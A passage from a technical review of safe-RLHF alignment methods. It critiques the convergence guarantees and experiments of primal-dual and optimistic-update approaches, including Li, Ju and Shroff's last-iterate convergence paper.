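The guarantee applies to a policy drawn at random from all K rounds, so it has the weakness of the mixture policies in the section on convergence. The data error also grows with the square root of the number of possible prompt-response pairs. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁵ ten-token responses, so the bound is too loose to be informative for a real language model. A second version of the algorithm collects new preferences during training and adds bonuses for unfamiliar responses. It does not need the original data to cover all relevant responses, but its bound still depends on the number of possible pairs.

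Because human feedback is expensive, the experiments used two simpler versions. One version kept λ at 1, 2, 3 or 4 throughout training, which makes it a fixed penalty. The other started from the λ = 2 model and adjusted the multiplier using an existing cost model from Safe RLHF, so it did need a third model. Less than an hour of this extra training clearly improved the scores.

Both versions outscored all the other methods on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with misconceptions. On the Safe RLHF test prompts, Dai and colleagues' final model did better, though it needed much more memory to train. The main comparison scored responses with reward and cost models from Safe RLHF. One of the versions had also used a closely related cost model to set λ, so some of its improvement may reflect how these models score responses more than it reflects safer responses.

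### Optimistic updates for language models

*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) extends the optimistic approach of Ding and colleagues to language models and gives a convergence guarantee for the final model.

In one convergence theorem, the distance of the latest policy and multiplier from the solution shrinks by a constant factor at each update. The theorem assumes Slater's condition, bounded rewards, a starting model that gives every possible response at least some minimum probability, and an algorithm that can set the probability of each response separately. With 10⁴⁵ possible responses, that minimum can be at most 10⁻⁴⁵.

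The guarantee is weaker for neural networks. The final policy reaches only a neighbourhood of the solution, whose size depends on the errors in each update and on the minimum probability. These errors accumulate, so if the distance to the solution shrinks by 1% per update, the bound on the remaining error is 200 times the error term for a single update.

Their small demonstration is essentially the one-state example with an added KL penalty of weight 0.05, which keeps the policy near its starting point of 0.3. With a step size of 0.6, the ordinary updates failed to converge, while the optimistic ones reached the solution. But near the solution, this KL penalty damps the updates as much as an entropy bonus of weight 0.05 would, so by the earlier calculation, simultaneous ordinary updates should also spiral inward if the step size is below about 0.24.

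Li and colleagues also chose large step sizes for their test on Alpaca-7B to make the ordinary method unstable. The policy's learning rate was about five times that of Safe RLHF, and the multiplier's was at least twelve times as high. The optimistic method met the average cost limit while keeping a competitive reward, and the ordinary method ended with worse safety scores. The test shows that optimism helps when the steps are too large, but not that it improves on a well-tuned multiplier. Li and colleagues used the same reward and cost models for training and evaluation.

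The experiment also differs from the theorem in that only the multiplier's update was optimistic, while the policy update was standard PPO. Over training, the optimistic gradients 2g_t − g_{t−1} sum to the total of the ordinary gradients plus one extra copy of the current gradient. The update is therefore a form of proportional-integral control with equal gains, applied to log λ. *ReLOAD* proved that optimism in the multiplier alone can fail to converge, though the KL penalty used here may supply the missing damping.
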